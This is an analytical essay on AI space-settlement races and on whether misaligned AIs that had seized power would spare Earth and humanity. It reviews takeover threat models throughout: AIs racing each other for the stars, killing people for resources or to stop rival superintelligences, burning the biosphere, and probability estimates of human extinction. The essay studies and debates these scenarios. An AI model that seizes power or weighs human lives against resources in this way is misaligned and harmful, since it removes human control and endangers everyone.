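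The late AI can also make up the delay by using more energy to launch a faster probe. Suppose the early AI launches at γ = 3.7, or 96.28% of light speed. Its probe takes 10.387 years to reach a star 10 light-years away. A probe that leaves a month later must cover the distance in 10.303 years to arrive at the same time, which requires 97.06% of light speed, or γ = 4.15. Kinetic energy is proportional to γ − 1, so it rises from 2.7 to 3.15 times the probe's rest energy, an increase of 17%. If the probe also has to carry fuel for an ideal brake, the late AI uses 26% more matter per kilogram delivered.

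For a galaxy a billion light-years away, a month is a tiny part of the trip. Ignoring the expansion of space, the late probe needs only 1.4 billionths more energy. When the delay is short compared with the journey, the extra share of energy is roughly

[(γ² − 1)^(3/2) / (γ − 1)] × (c × d/L).

The table gives the extra energy per probe needed to make up a month.

| Distance to target | Rival at γ = 3.7 | Rival at γ = 10 | Rival at γ = 100 |
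|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 17% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 100 light-years | 1.4% | 10% | Impossible |
| 100,000 light-years | 0.0014% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 1 billion light-years | 1.4 parts in a billion | 9 parts in a billion | 0.8 parts in a million |

For the table entries marked "impossible", even light leaving a month late would arrive after the rival's probe. A probe at γ = 10 finishes a ten-light-year trip only 18 days after light that left at the same time.

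For distant targets, leaving late can be an advantage. Suppose the early AI spends all its resources on a billion probes at γ = 3.7, each bound for a different galaxy about a billion light-years away. A late AI with equal resources observes the launch and, a month later, sends slightly faster probes to the same galaxies. It runs out of resources one or two galaxies short of a billion, but its probes reach all the others first.

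The late AI can't make up lost time this way once both sides fly as fast as their probes can survive. Then v₁ and v₂ are equal, the condition reduces to 0 > d, and spending more energy doesn't help. Racers with light seeds would probably reach that speed, since dust and heat limit such seeds long before the energy supply does. Heavier shielding might raise the limit a little, but the early AI could use it too.

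### Luck on the way

Suppose both AIs fly at the speed limit, but small errors and accidents scatter each side's arrival times in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If one AI launches late by a time d much shorter than σ, its share of the galaxies falls below half by about 0.28 × d/σ.

With a scatter of one year, an AI that leaves a month late wins 47.7% of the galaxies instead of 50%. This loss of 2.3 percentage points is over a billion times what it would lose from the same delay without a rival. With a scatter of a thousand years, it loses about 0.002% of the galaxies, which is still over a million times the loss without a rival.

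Nobody knows how large the scatter in arrival times would be. An uncorrected speed error of one part in a billion changes the arrival time by about a year on a journey of a billion light-years, but by only a third of a second over ten light-years. Random errors might therefore outweigh a month's delay at distant galaxies, but they would rarely help the late AI at a nearby star.

The early AI's lost probes can help the late AI much more. If the early AI sends each galaxy just enough probes for one to survive on average, and losses are independent, all of its probes to a given galaxy fail 37% of the time. A late AI that sends the same number has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. It therefore wins about 23% of the galaxies, provided they are still within reach when it launches. The early AI can cut its chance of failure to 1% per galaxy by sending enough probes for 4.6 to survive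 on average.

Sandberg thinks these gambles might lead racers to launch probes that will probably fail. A richer AI can push a poorer one towards risky probes and targets while settling the safe targets itself. Launching first also becomes more tempting once probes reach the speed limit, because a late AI can no longer catch up by designing faster ones.

### Secrecy and unequal resources

According to Sandberg, if two groups start at the same time and can see each other's moves, the one with more resources wins every target. It sends probes of the same mass as its rival's to the same places and uses its extra energy to make them faster.

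A poorer AI could send fewer, faster probes instead. Suppose the richer AI divides 20 units of energy equally among probes to ten stars, and the poorer AI has 10 units. If the poorer AI targets only four of those stars, it can give each probe 2.5 units against its rival's two and arrive first at all four. But if the richer AI anticipates this, it can spend slightly more than 10 units on those four stars and still have nearly 10 for the other six, which the poorer AI has no energy left to reach. The poorer AI therefore needs surprise, and Sandberg expects racers to choose some of their targets at random.

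Game theorists call this kind of contest a Colonel Blotto game. In the standard version, each side secretly divides a fixed budget among many equally valuable targets, and whoever spends more on a target gets it. When both sides play well, a side with half its opponent's budget wins a quarter of the targets on average. Secrecy therefore makes the result much less one-sided, and it does the same for a late launch as long as both AIs are below the speed limit and neither sees where the other is aiming. For galaxies a billion light-years away, leaving a month late is then like having a budget a few billionths smaller, and the late AI loses about that fraction of the targets.

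A late AI could also look for targets that its rival has ignored. It would find few if the rival wanted everything, because launching at every target would take relatively little energy. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from a research group that studies very fast AI progress, estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's output would be enough to send small, nearly light-speed craft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy outside it. But an AI satisfied with a few thousand stars might not compete for most of these targets.

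Unequal rivals may also prefer different launch dates. Sandberg argues that the richer AI has little reason to launch early unless its advantage in resources outweighs the speed it would gain by waiting for better technology. Rational rivals might therefore all wait until their technology stops improving. That would favour the richer AI, so the poorer one might do better to launch early and in secret.

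### Gathering resources nearby first

Even an AI with far fewer resources than its rival can win a long-range race by launching later, if it uses the delay to collect more. In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. One has 80% of a solar system's resources, uses them all on an immediate launch at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. The other has 20%. If it also launched immediately, it would travel at only 0.55c and take 361 years.

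Instead it spreads to nearby stars at 0.55c. It gathers 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources per cubic light-year, then spends them on a dash to the destination and arrives after 214 years. Sandberg's formula for the total time is

T(t) = t + (L/c) × (1 + kt³) / √[kt³(kt³ + 2)],

where t is the time spent gathering and k measures how quickly the captured resources grow relative to the mass of the probes. The gathered resources grow with the cube of t, because they fill a sphere. With the numbers in the example, the best time to stop is after about 12 years. By then the sphere is between six and seven light-years in radius and contains about five solar systems' worth of resources, enough for a γ of about 6. The group loses if it gathers for less than 7 years or more than 40.

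The formula assumes that the group can immediately use what it captures. Sandberg warns that the strategy may fail if putting those resources to use takes long, and cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years. With that delay, the poorer group would arrive after about 254 years and lose. The strategy would then work only if the destination were more than about 280 light-years away.

Sandberg also calls the richer group's launch a major strategic mistake, since it could have claimed the same nearby stars first and then launched to distant ones. This makes the nearest stars important out of proportion to their number. Lost time is also hardest to make up there, as the 17% in the first row of the table shows. If the sun alone can power seeds to their speed limit, gathering more energy can't make them faster, and an AI that delays its launch to do so only falls behind.

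### If claims aren't safe

*Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first division of them could last indefinitely. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the groups with the most power when settlement began would keep that power. A short delay could therefore have permanent effects, but only if the owner of a system can defend it from the moment of arrival.

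Sandberg treats claims as secure because owners can threaten to destroy what they hold, but a 30-gram seed that landed a month ago can't threaten to destroy a star. It has little to defend itself with and almost nothing to destroy. If two seeds landed a month apart and their industries doubled every five years, the first seed's industry would be only about 1% larger than the second's.

The first-comer rule is least convincing for short delays. An AI that arrived a century late might face an industry that had doubled 20 more times than its own and was about a million times as large. One that arrived a month late could land on another asteroid and start building, unless industry doubled fast enough for the first AI to fortify the system within that month. If industry doubled every week, the first AI's industry would be about 20 times as large as the second's by the end of the month.

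If claimed systems can be taken by force even after their owners have built defences, the outcome depends less on who arrived first and more on total strength. A late AI might then win a system by sending more equipment, but it would have to bring that equipment across interstellar space, while the owner could use the system's own star and planets.

### The race to industrialize the solar system

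AIs need factories, energy collectors and launchers before they can send seeds at the speed limit. If each AI's industry doubles in size every T years, one that starts later by a time τ has

2^(−τ/T)

times the leader's resources while both keep growing at that rate. A lag of one doubling time leaves it with half. A month's lag leaves it with 99% of the leader's resources if industry doubles every five years, 94% if it doubles every year, and 5% if it doubles every week.

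Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to countries. It estimates that physical capital might double in about a year once AI can do all the work people do, and considers it plausible that mature technology could double it in weeks. It also argues that growth may keep speeding up, because more output pays for more AI workers, who produce still more output. In its simplest model, output follows

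Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The larger economy then grows faster, so its lead widens. If it starts with twice its rival's output, it has 11 times as much after growing tenfold and 101 times as much after growing a hundredfold.

The model leaves out trade and copying. Economies that trade can grow together, so a single leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined. Laggards can also copy inventions that the leader worked hard to develop, an objection Forethought finds fairly convincing. A country would need a large, coordinated effort to stop the copying. Forethought expects a company to manage this more easily because it is better coordinated, and the same argument seems to apply to a single AI. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter adds that leaks and spying would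 fall sharply once AIs did the sensitive research and no humans knew the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

A lead in growth lasts only until the leader runs out of resources, unless it can claim those its rivals need. If two AIs had separate planets of the same size, the late one would eventually fill its own and catch up. If both drew on Mercury and one was a doubling behind, the leader would have two-thirds of the planet when it ran out, and the late AI would be left permanently with one-third. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so almost all of the solar system's energy could still be claimed this way. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of the world economy could take more than 90% of it. Other countries might see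 the danger and insist on shares proportional to their size.

Being first may bring further advantages. In November 2026, Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter introduced a podcast on the subject with researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson. It lists several advantages, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn by trial and error, robots built for space, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. According to the newsletter, SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The guests also discuss how rivals might fight back, for example by hacking, jamming or striking launch sites.

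An AI may not need to be much larger than its rival when it launches. If a few hours of the sun's output can send seeds everywhere, both AIs might soon have enough energy. But an AI whose industry grows a week behind the leader's would also be ready to launch a week later, and if both AIs' seeds travel at the speed limit, that delay could make it lose every contested target. The leader might also use its larger industry to prevent the launch, for instance by building collectors closer to the sun that shade its rival's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a first mover's settlement could begin before anyone else could intercept it, because nothing travels faster than light. It suggests that agreements made far enough in advance could replace such a race.

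Fast growth also affects when AIs would choose to launch. Suppose the energy available for each probe doubles every year. An AI aiming at a galaxy a billion light-years away would gain by waiting until its probes could reach a γ of about 20,000, because until then another year of growth would shorten the trip by more than a year. By Sandberg's estimates, dust and heating limit most designs to a far lower γ. Both AIs would therefore do best to keep building until their probes could reach that limit, and then launch immediately. A delay while building would matter mainly by postponing the launch.

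### Rivals from elsewhere

A civilization that starts in another galaxy is a much less urgent rival. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, worked out the border between two civilizations that expand at the same speed and keep whatever they reach first. Let r₁ and r₂ be the comoving distances from a point to the places where the earlier and later civilizations started. If the earlier one has already spread to a radius of 2A when the later one sets out, they meet wherever

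r₁ − r₂ = 2A.

This gives a curved surface called a hyperboloid. It crosses the straight line between the two homes at a distance A from the midpoint, on the later civilization's side.

If the later civilization waits another year, its rival's frontier advances v light-years, where v is the speed of both frontiers as a fraction of light speed. Both frontiers then close the remaining gap, so the meeting point moves only half as far. A year's delay moves the border by at most half a light-year along the line between the two civilizations, and a month's delay by at most a twenty-fourth of a light-year. Away from that line, the border moves further, but still by a tiny distance compared with hundreds of millions of light-years.

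In their "grabby aliens" model, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations, which expand and visibly change the regions they control, already hold 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. We might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If our borders with them lay as far away as light travels in that time, a month's delay would lose us between 6 and 60 parts in 100 billion of our eventual territory, compared with 1.5 parts in 100 billion without any rivals. Even in the largest territory they predict, with 30 million galaxies, the loss would be at most about a fiftieth of a galaxy.

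Their estimates assume that we would notice a grabby civilization in our sky. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this assumption, since machines might expand without visibly changing galaxies. Hanson and colleagues also infer that expansion must be fast, but *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) shows that the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning about our own existence, favors slow expansion. Slow expansion would leave more empty places where civilizations like ours could arise, so the rule weights each possible speed v by 1/v³. This multiplies the odds of 10% of light speed against 90% by 729. A failed search for expanding civilizations would reverse some of that shift. At 10% of light speed, a year's delay would move the border by only a twentieth of a light-year.

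Aliens with a head start of millions or billions of years could still take a great deal from us. If we saw a civilization 3 billion light-years away starting to expand at 90% of light speed, its frontier would already be 2.7 billion light-years closer to us. Even if we left today at the same speed, we would meet it only 150 million light-years from home. Olson finds that above about 75% of light speed, a higher speed limit for everyone would leave us with less space, because the other side's head start would outweigh our gain in reach. Two such civilizations, each 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in our sky, could eventually stop our expansion in every direction.

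Sandberg suggests that a racer expecting to meet aliens concentrate on targets about as far away as the typical spacing between civilizations. There are few resources much closer than that, and someone else will probably have claimed those much further away.

The same geometry explains why a neighbour in the solar system is much more dangerous. Suppose two AIs launch seeds at nearly the speed of light, one from near the sun and the other from near Jupiter, 43 light-minutes away. If they launch together and every seed keeps to its schedule, each AI gets half the sky. If the AI near Jupiter launches 21.5 minutes late, the hyperboloid narrows and that AI gets a quarter. If it launches 43 minutes late, it gets nothing, because the other AI's seeds have already passed Jupiter.

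## What leaving Earth intact costs, and whether an AI would pay it

An AI in sole control of the solar system can delay expanding into space and lose very little. It would still need a reason to accept even that tiny loss and let us live. People who study the question mostly agree that an AI would give up little by sparing us, but they disagree about what that implies.

How much an AI would give up depends on what it spares. It could scan every human brain, keep only the uploads and use the whole planet, or it could keep people alive in shelters while its industry ruined the land and sea outside. It would give up the most by sparing Earth with its oceans, climate and sunlight.

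### The price in time

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates what each option would require if misaligned AIs, which act against their developers' intentions, had seized effectively all power. Keeping people only as uploads might use about a trillionth of the resources the AIs could ever reach. Keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth would use more resources than keeping people alive, though probably still less than a billionth of the total. In the comments, Greenblatt estimated that preserving Earth would delay expansion by less than three years, and probably by less than one.

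Greenblatt treats delay as the AI's main loss from leaving Earth intact, because humans need so little else. Giving them a star a few decades after the takeover would take far less than one part in 10²⁰ of the AI's resources. A month's delay would put billions of stars out of its reach.

An AI that launches a year late loses about 1.8 parts in 10 billion of the reachable galaxies. At this rate, it would lose a billionth of them by launching five and a half years late, and a trillionth by launching two days late. The table applies the same rate to Greenblatt's estimates.

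| What the AI spares | Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Stars lost, out of 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human minds as uploads | 2 days | 1 in a trillion | 10 billion |
| People in shelters | 1 month | 1.5 in 100 billion | 150 billion |
| A living Earth, probable limit | 1 year | 1.8 in 10 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| A living Earth, upper limit | 3 years | 5.5 in 10 billion | 5.5 trillion |

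Uploading people may not save an AI much time compared with sheltering them. Greenblatt points out that either way, the AI has to gather people up before its industry kills them, and this could take about equally long. With shelters, the AI could keep building at full speed until it was able to make them, and pause only while it moved people in.

A very stingy AI might not even scan anyone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay arguing that humanity will probably survive with a tiny share of the universe, considers an AI that rebuilds humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Humanity would still have a future, but everyone now alive would die.

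### Earth's share of the light

Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. An AI that captured all the rest would need ten more microseconds to power a six-hour launch like the one Armstrong and Sandberg describe. With their 500-ton replicator, the launch would take 11,400 years, and leaving Earth its light would add less than three minutes.

Leaving a gap of exactly the right size is harder, because collectors closer to the sun orbit faster than Earth and keep crossing the line between Earth and the sun. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discuss the problem in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

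A fixed gap could instead run all the way around the swarm, in line with Earth's orbit. The sun is about a hundred times as wide as Earth, and light from its whole face has to get through. At Mercury's distance, the gap must therefore be about 860,000 kilometres wide, which takes up 0.7% of the swarm. If the sun were a point, the gap would take up about 0.004%.

Collectors can't stay out of the ring, because any orbit tilted relative to Earth's crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per orbit. But they could turn edge-on to the sun whenever they passed between it and Earth. About 14 collectors in a million would be edge-on at any moment, and the AI would lose that share of its power. It could recover most of this with more collectors further out, which would catch the light that came through the gap but missed Earth. Or it could close the gap and light Earth with lamps. Even if only a tenth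 of the energy reached Earth as useful light, the lamps would use less than five billionths of the sun's output.

The swarm would also give off heat. If an AI used all the sun's energy and radiated the waste evenly in every direction, the swarm would send Earth about as much heat as the sun does now. This heat and the sunlight coming through a gap in the swarm would together warm the surface by more than 50°C, so the AI would have to point its radiators away from us. With no gap, the same heat could keep Earth from freezing, but plants would die in the dark.

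Even if the AI didn't care about Earth, it would have to steer its collectors constantly to keep them from colliding. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes work by the astronomer Brian Lacki showing that collisions in an abandoned swarm begin after roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at Mercury's distance, that is 88 days. Keeping a gap open would add a little to the steering the AI was already doing.

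These delays are all small. Even the full ring would add less than three minutes to a six-hour launch. It would add 84 years to the 11,400-year launch, but turning the collectors edge-on only when necessary would reduce that to about two months. The AI also wouldn't face any of these delays until the swarm was nearly finished.

### Earth's share of the matter

An AI that spared Earth would give up slightly more than half the mass of the four rocky planets. But Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of solar collectors needs only half of Mercury, which has one-eighteenth of Earth's mass, and once the swarm has captured all the sun's light, more collectors would add no power. Earth is also only about 0.2% of the mass of all the planets, including the giants. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a discussion of artificial superintelligences, suggested that national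 parks take up a similar or larger share of Earth's land.

Mining material for use in space also takes more energy on Earth than on any other rocky planet. Lifting a kilogram off Earth and out of its gravity takes about 62 megajoules, compared with 9 for Mercury and 3 for the Moon. Taking the whole planet apart would use about a week of the sun's total output, compared with little more than an hour for Mercury.

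Earth's matter would be worth much more to an AI that could convert mass into energy without loss, as Sandberg assumes in his budget for a race. Earth would then supply as much energy as the sun emits in 44 million years. Jupiter would supply 318 times as much as Earth, so even this AI wouldn't need to start with Earth.

### Heat from industry on Earth

An AI's industry could make Earth too hot to live on long before it used up the planet's rock. In the comments on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called climate damage from rapid industrial growth more important and more plausible than the loss of sunlight.

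Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of energy. After about six doublings, our energy use would add 1% to the heat Earth radiates to space, which would warm the surface by 0.7°C before feedbacks such as extra water vapour. After about nine doublings, it would add 10% and warm the surface by 7°C, again before feedbacks.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate that energy use growing by about 1% a year would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Energy use would double about 14 times in that period. An industry whose energy use doubled every year would grow by the same factor in about 14 years, and one whose energy use doubled every week would do so in just over three months.

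An AI that didn't mind killing us could keep growing on Earth for longer. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might boil the oceans to cool its computers. Boiling them away would absorb about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, which is as much energy as the sun emits in ten seconds, or as humanity would use in six million years at the present rate. If an industry started at our current energy use and doubled every year, the oceans could absorb all its heat for about 22 years.

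To keep Earth habitable, then, the AI might have to move its growth into space about 15 doublings sooner. Moving sooner doesn't stop its growth, and causes a delay only if industry grows more slowly in space. If the AI can lift the same share of its industry off the planet whenever it leaves, the delay is

15 × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth).

If industry doubled every month on Earth and took 10% longer to double in space, the AI would lose about six weeks. If it doubled every year on Earth and every two years in space, the AI would lose 15 years and therefore nearly three billionths of the reachable galaxies. Greenblatt's estimate of less than a billionth therefore holds only if industry grows either very fast or almost as fast in space as on Earth.

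### Leaving the crust alone

A stricter AI might refuse to mine Earth's crust at all. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought it could matter a great deal whether an AI started its swarm with material from Earth or had to start with material from the Moon and then Mercury.

Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. At a kilogram per square metre, the panels would weigh 1,000 tonnes, and an AI could make them from a billionth of what humans have already built. Sparing Earth's crust would therefore delay an AI by at most 31 years, even compared with one that mined Earth and finished its swarm instantly. With that delay, it would lose about six billionths of the reachable galaxies.

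The real difference would be smaller, because dismantling Earth also takes time. A larger shipment from Earth would reduce it further. Growing from one square kilometre of panels to a full swarm in 31 years takes about 55 doublings of slightly less than seven months each. If the AI sent a thousand times as much equipment at the start, it could skip ten doublings and save between five and six years.

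A ban on mining the crust therefore makes a billionth possible but not certain. Most of the delay comes from the first steps, when the AI has few machines in space and every shipment matters. Mining Earth would help most at that stage, but a small amount of mining in deserts or under the sea would also help, without making the planet uninhabitable.

### Burning the biosphere

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would use us and every other living thing as fuel. He says, from memory, that a square metre of biosphere contains about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to it in a day. That is about right for an average square metre of land.

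Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2.2 × 10²² joules. The sun emits that much energy in just under 60 microseconds. The same amount would meet humanity's current energy use for about 35 years, so it would help an AI most while its industry was small. But the sunlight that reaches Earth carries as much energy every 35 hours.

Christiano calls the biosphere's energy a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping Earth livable. But Soares's argument doesn't depend on a large gain. If that energy let an AI launch 60 microseconds sooner, the AI would gain about three stars on average. An AI with no concern for living things would burn Earth's organisms for that gain, as long as harvesting them took less energy than burning them released.

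Another reason for an AI to kill people, according to Soares, is that they might build a second superintelligence. Shulman replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take little energy compared with what that person needs to live. Christiano likewise thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the danger from us to almost nothing with less than a trillionth of its resources. Once an AI is securely in control, guarding people takes few resources beyond those needed to spare them.

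### Asking a billionaire for $77

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that being able to do without Earth easily is no reason to expect superintelligent AIs to spare it. He is responding to a common argument for optimism, that the solar system is so large that they won't need Earth. Earth intercepts a small fraction of the sun's light, and the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but you wouldn't expect him to unless he wanted to.

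Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want to keep people alive, it would need little power to do so. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would spare even this only if it preferred human survival to everything else it could do with the same power. They compare this to keeping 41 stones in your house, which you could easily do but probably don't.

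Yudkowsky also doesn't expect humans to offer enough in trade to make up for the resources they use. The law of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land and sunlight it needs to survive. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than their hay.

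Some people hope instead for an AI that would be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that companies profit from AIs that persist with hard problems, so they would replace one that didn't try. An AI with hundreds of modest goals would still want the rest of the sunlight if it had even one other goal that more energy would always help it achieve.

In the discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, several people objected to its billionaire analogy. Arnault has given away around $100 million, roughly 0.1% of his wealth, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for others would have been right. Another commenter thought humanity's request was more like asking for a pension. Suppose you founded a company that earned you $77 a year, and Arnault took it over and grew it until it earned $170 billion a year. You might reasonably expect him to keep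 paying you $77 a year.

These objections don't refute Yudkowsky's narrow claim that having little to lose by doing something is not a reason to do it. But they make the Arnault analogy less useful for predicting what an AI would do, because they suggest reasons it might care about the people who built it. Arnault gives money to causes he chooses, and the dispute is over whether an AI would choose humanity as one of its causes.

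### Caring by the star or by the share

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI that cares slightly about us needn't devote a slight share of its resources to us. If saving Earth means giving up a galaxy, the AI has to prefer Earth to everything it could do with about a hundred billion stars. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will fill a fruit bowl entirely with peaches, unless they want variety, rather than make 1% of it apples.

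To see how much this matters, let N be the number of stars within reach and c the share of them that the AI would lose by sparing Earth. If it values every star equally and values Earth as much as W stars, it spares Earth only if

W > cN.

For a year's delay, with 10²² stars in reach, W must be at least 1.8 trillion. If the AI is instead willing to spend a fixed share α of its resources on Earth, it spares the planet if

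α > c,

and for the same delay α need only be 1.8 parts in 10 billion. The size of the universe matters only to the AI that counts stars. The more stars it can reach, the less likely it is to spare Earth, even though Earth becomes a smaller part of what it could own.

Greenblatt accepts that an AI could weakly prefer our survival and still choose an extra galaxy over it. But Greenblatt defines slight caring as a willingness to devote about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources to us, even after learning how much could be done with them. Humans seem to care about some things in this way. Greenblatt thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

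Another commenter found it bizarre to expect a superintelligence to judge a loss by its share of the total rather than its absolute size. Humans often ignore the size of what is at stake, but the commenter thought an AI that generally did so would be much less capable. Greenblatt replied that an advanced AI might not value every extra star equally, and might care about more than how matter ends up arranged. Greenblatt conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement would have no reason to keep humans just because they were there first.

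Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* describes a kind of niceness that would give an AI a reason to leave Earth intact. A nice visitor who woke up in an alien civilization wouldn't kill everyone there, even if the visitor had different goals and could get away with it. Carlsmith thinks a key part of this niceness is responding directly to what the agents you meet want. An AI that was nice in this way wouldn't compare Earth with the best possible use of its atoms.

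Another of Greenblatt's critics compared the matter needed to keep a human alive with the computing that the same matter could do. The critic supposed that a human needs about eight tonnes, including life support, and that an ideal computer of that mass performs about 10³⁹ operations a second. In one second it would do as much as all of today's computers could do in three billion years. An AI that valued computation above all would have no use for people in bodies. Greenblatt asked whether humans would take the matter of aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet, and thought it reasonably plausible that an AI would share our reluctance to do so.

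Slight concern for humanity might also have to compete with many other slight concerns. If an AI divided its resources equally among ten billion things it cared about, each would get a ten-billionth. That share would be enough for the one-month delay Greenblatt estimates for shelters, but not for a year's delay to preserve Earth.

### Where a little kindness might come from

Christiano makes the best-known case that AIs might be slightly kind, again in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guesses that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment, or to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about. He even expects them to spend that much on treating fictional characters well.

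Christiano also argues that intelligent minds probably form their preferences in a messy way. An AI would have interacted with the civilization that created it, and could easily come to care slightly about what happened to that civilization. It would gain so few resources by killing us that even a weak preference for or against our survival would outweigh them. Christiano therefore accepts a 50% chance that an AI wouldn't care at all, but thinks 90% is much too confident.

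Human kindness is the strongest evidence for this view, but it is only one example. Evolution did not specifically select for kindness to powerless strangers, yet many people show it, at least when it requires little sacrifice. A critic can reply that our kindness came from circumstances AIs don't share, such as living in small groups and raising children. Christiano answers that training also pushes AIs towards kindness, since it rewards them for helping people and exposes them to human writing. Nobody has shown that an AI trained this way would still be kind after taking over the world.

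*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also expects training to leave AIs with some concern for humans. It compares this concern to how people would probably feel about a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most wouldn't want to let it die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. A critic replied that humans have a poor record with indigenous peoples and endangered species, so an AI trained on our behaviour might not treat us any better.

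An AI that cared nothing for humans could still spare them if others offered it something in return. Greenblatt considers aliens the AI might eventually meet, and distant agents it could deal with only by predicting what they would do. But a commenter pointed out that these trading partners might want frozen copies of humans or a zoo, and that an AI could satisfy more of them by storing brain scans than by preserving Earth. Trade therefore gives an AI more reason to keep a record of humans than to leave Earth intact.

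### The wrong kind of care

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of us, and he counts that as killing us. People who want to preserve nature might still remove painful parasites if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might alter us in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website. An AI that devoted a billionth of the universe to letting free people get what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for everyone's death. It might keep humanity to the moral standards of the 2020s forever, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise mostly for them. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to illustrate how many outcomes could follow from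 a slight preference that sounds good, and they don't expect any particular one.

The messy preferences that might make an AI kind could also make it cruel. In the discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one commenter asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its preferences to protecting weak agents wouldn't devote another trillionth to enjoying power over them. If keeping humans alive takes few resources, they are more likely to survive but no more likely to live well, because keeping them alive to suffer would also take few resources.

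Greenblatt agrees that an AI might want to change humans or Earth, but thinks it fairly natural for an AI to respect the wishes of existing agents. If the AI would spend resources to keep people as they want to be, it would need only a small amount more to keep them in bodies rather than as uploads. Much of the disagreement is about how common such respect would be among minds that humans train without fully understanding them, which calculations about sunlight can't settle.

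### Greenblatt's odds

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs which have taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, whether from kindness or trade, and about a 20% chance that this motivation wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or competing with each other. Together, these estimates give about a 70% chance that the AIs would have a small motivation and that it would be enough. Greenblatt also gives a 30% chance that the motivation would be much stronger, so that the AIs would be willing to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping humans alive.

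After further adjustments, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. When he adds deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people, he estimates that about half of everyone alive would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

Greenblatt later became somewhat less hopeful, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something equally bad to them, to 35%. The same update gives a 35% chance that AIs would care about us enough, for our own sake, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on our survival. A ten-billionth corresponds to a delay of six to seven months, so an AI willing to give up no more than that could provide shelters but might not leave Earth intact.

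These are one person's guesses, and Greenblatt describes the original post as "pretty low-effort notes". A commenter on Redwood Research's version gave only a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would care even slightly. Greenblatt's 20% for insufficient motivation also includes competition between AIs, which could make an AI lose far more from the same delay. The chance should be lower for an AI in sole control, though Greenblatt doesn't say by how much.

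### When the cost would decide

For a single AI that already holds power securely, the amount it would lose by leaving Earth intact affects its choice only if its values fall within a narrow range. If it cares nothing for humans, it will take Earth even if it gains only three extra stars. If it would give up a millionth of its resources to keep Earth as it is, it will spare the planet even if that means a 31-year delay, which would lose it less than a hundredth of that amount. If the share it would give up is between about a trillionth and a hundred-millionth, its choice depends on the engineering details.

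Within that range, whether the AI spares Earth also depends on what it values. An AI that values only the survival of human minds has no reason to build shelters if it can scan everyone sooner. One that wants people to stay physically alive may build shelters but then boil the oceans. The AI will spare Earth only if it accepts the additional delay for the sake of the planet itself, or because the people living there want to stay.

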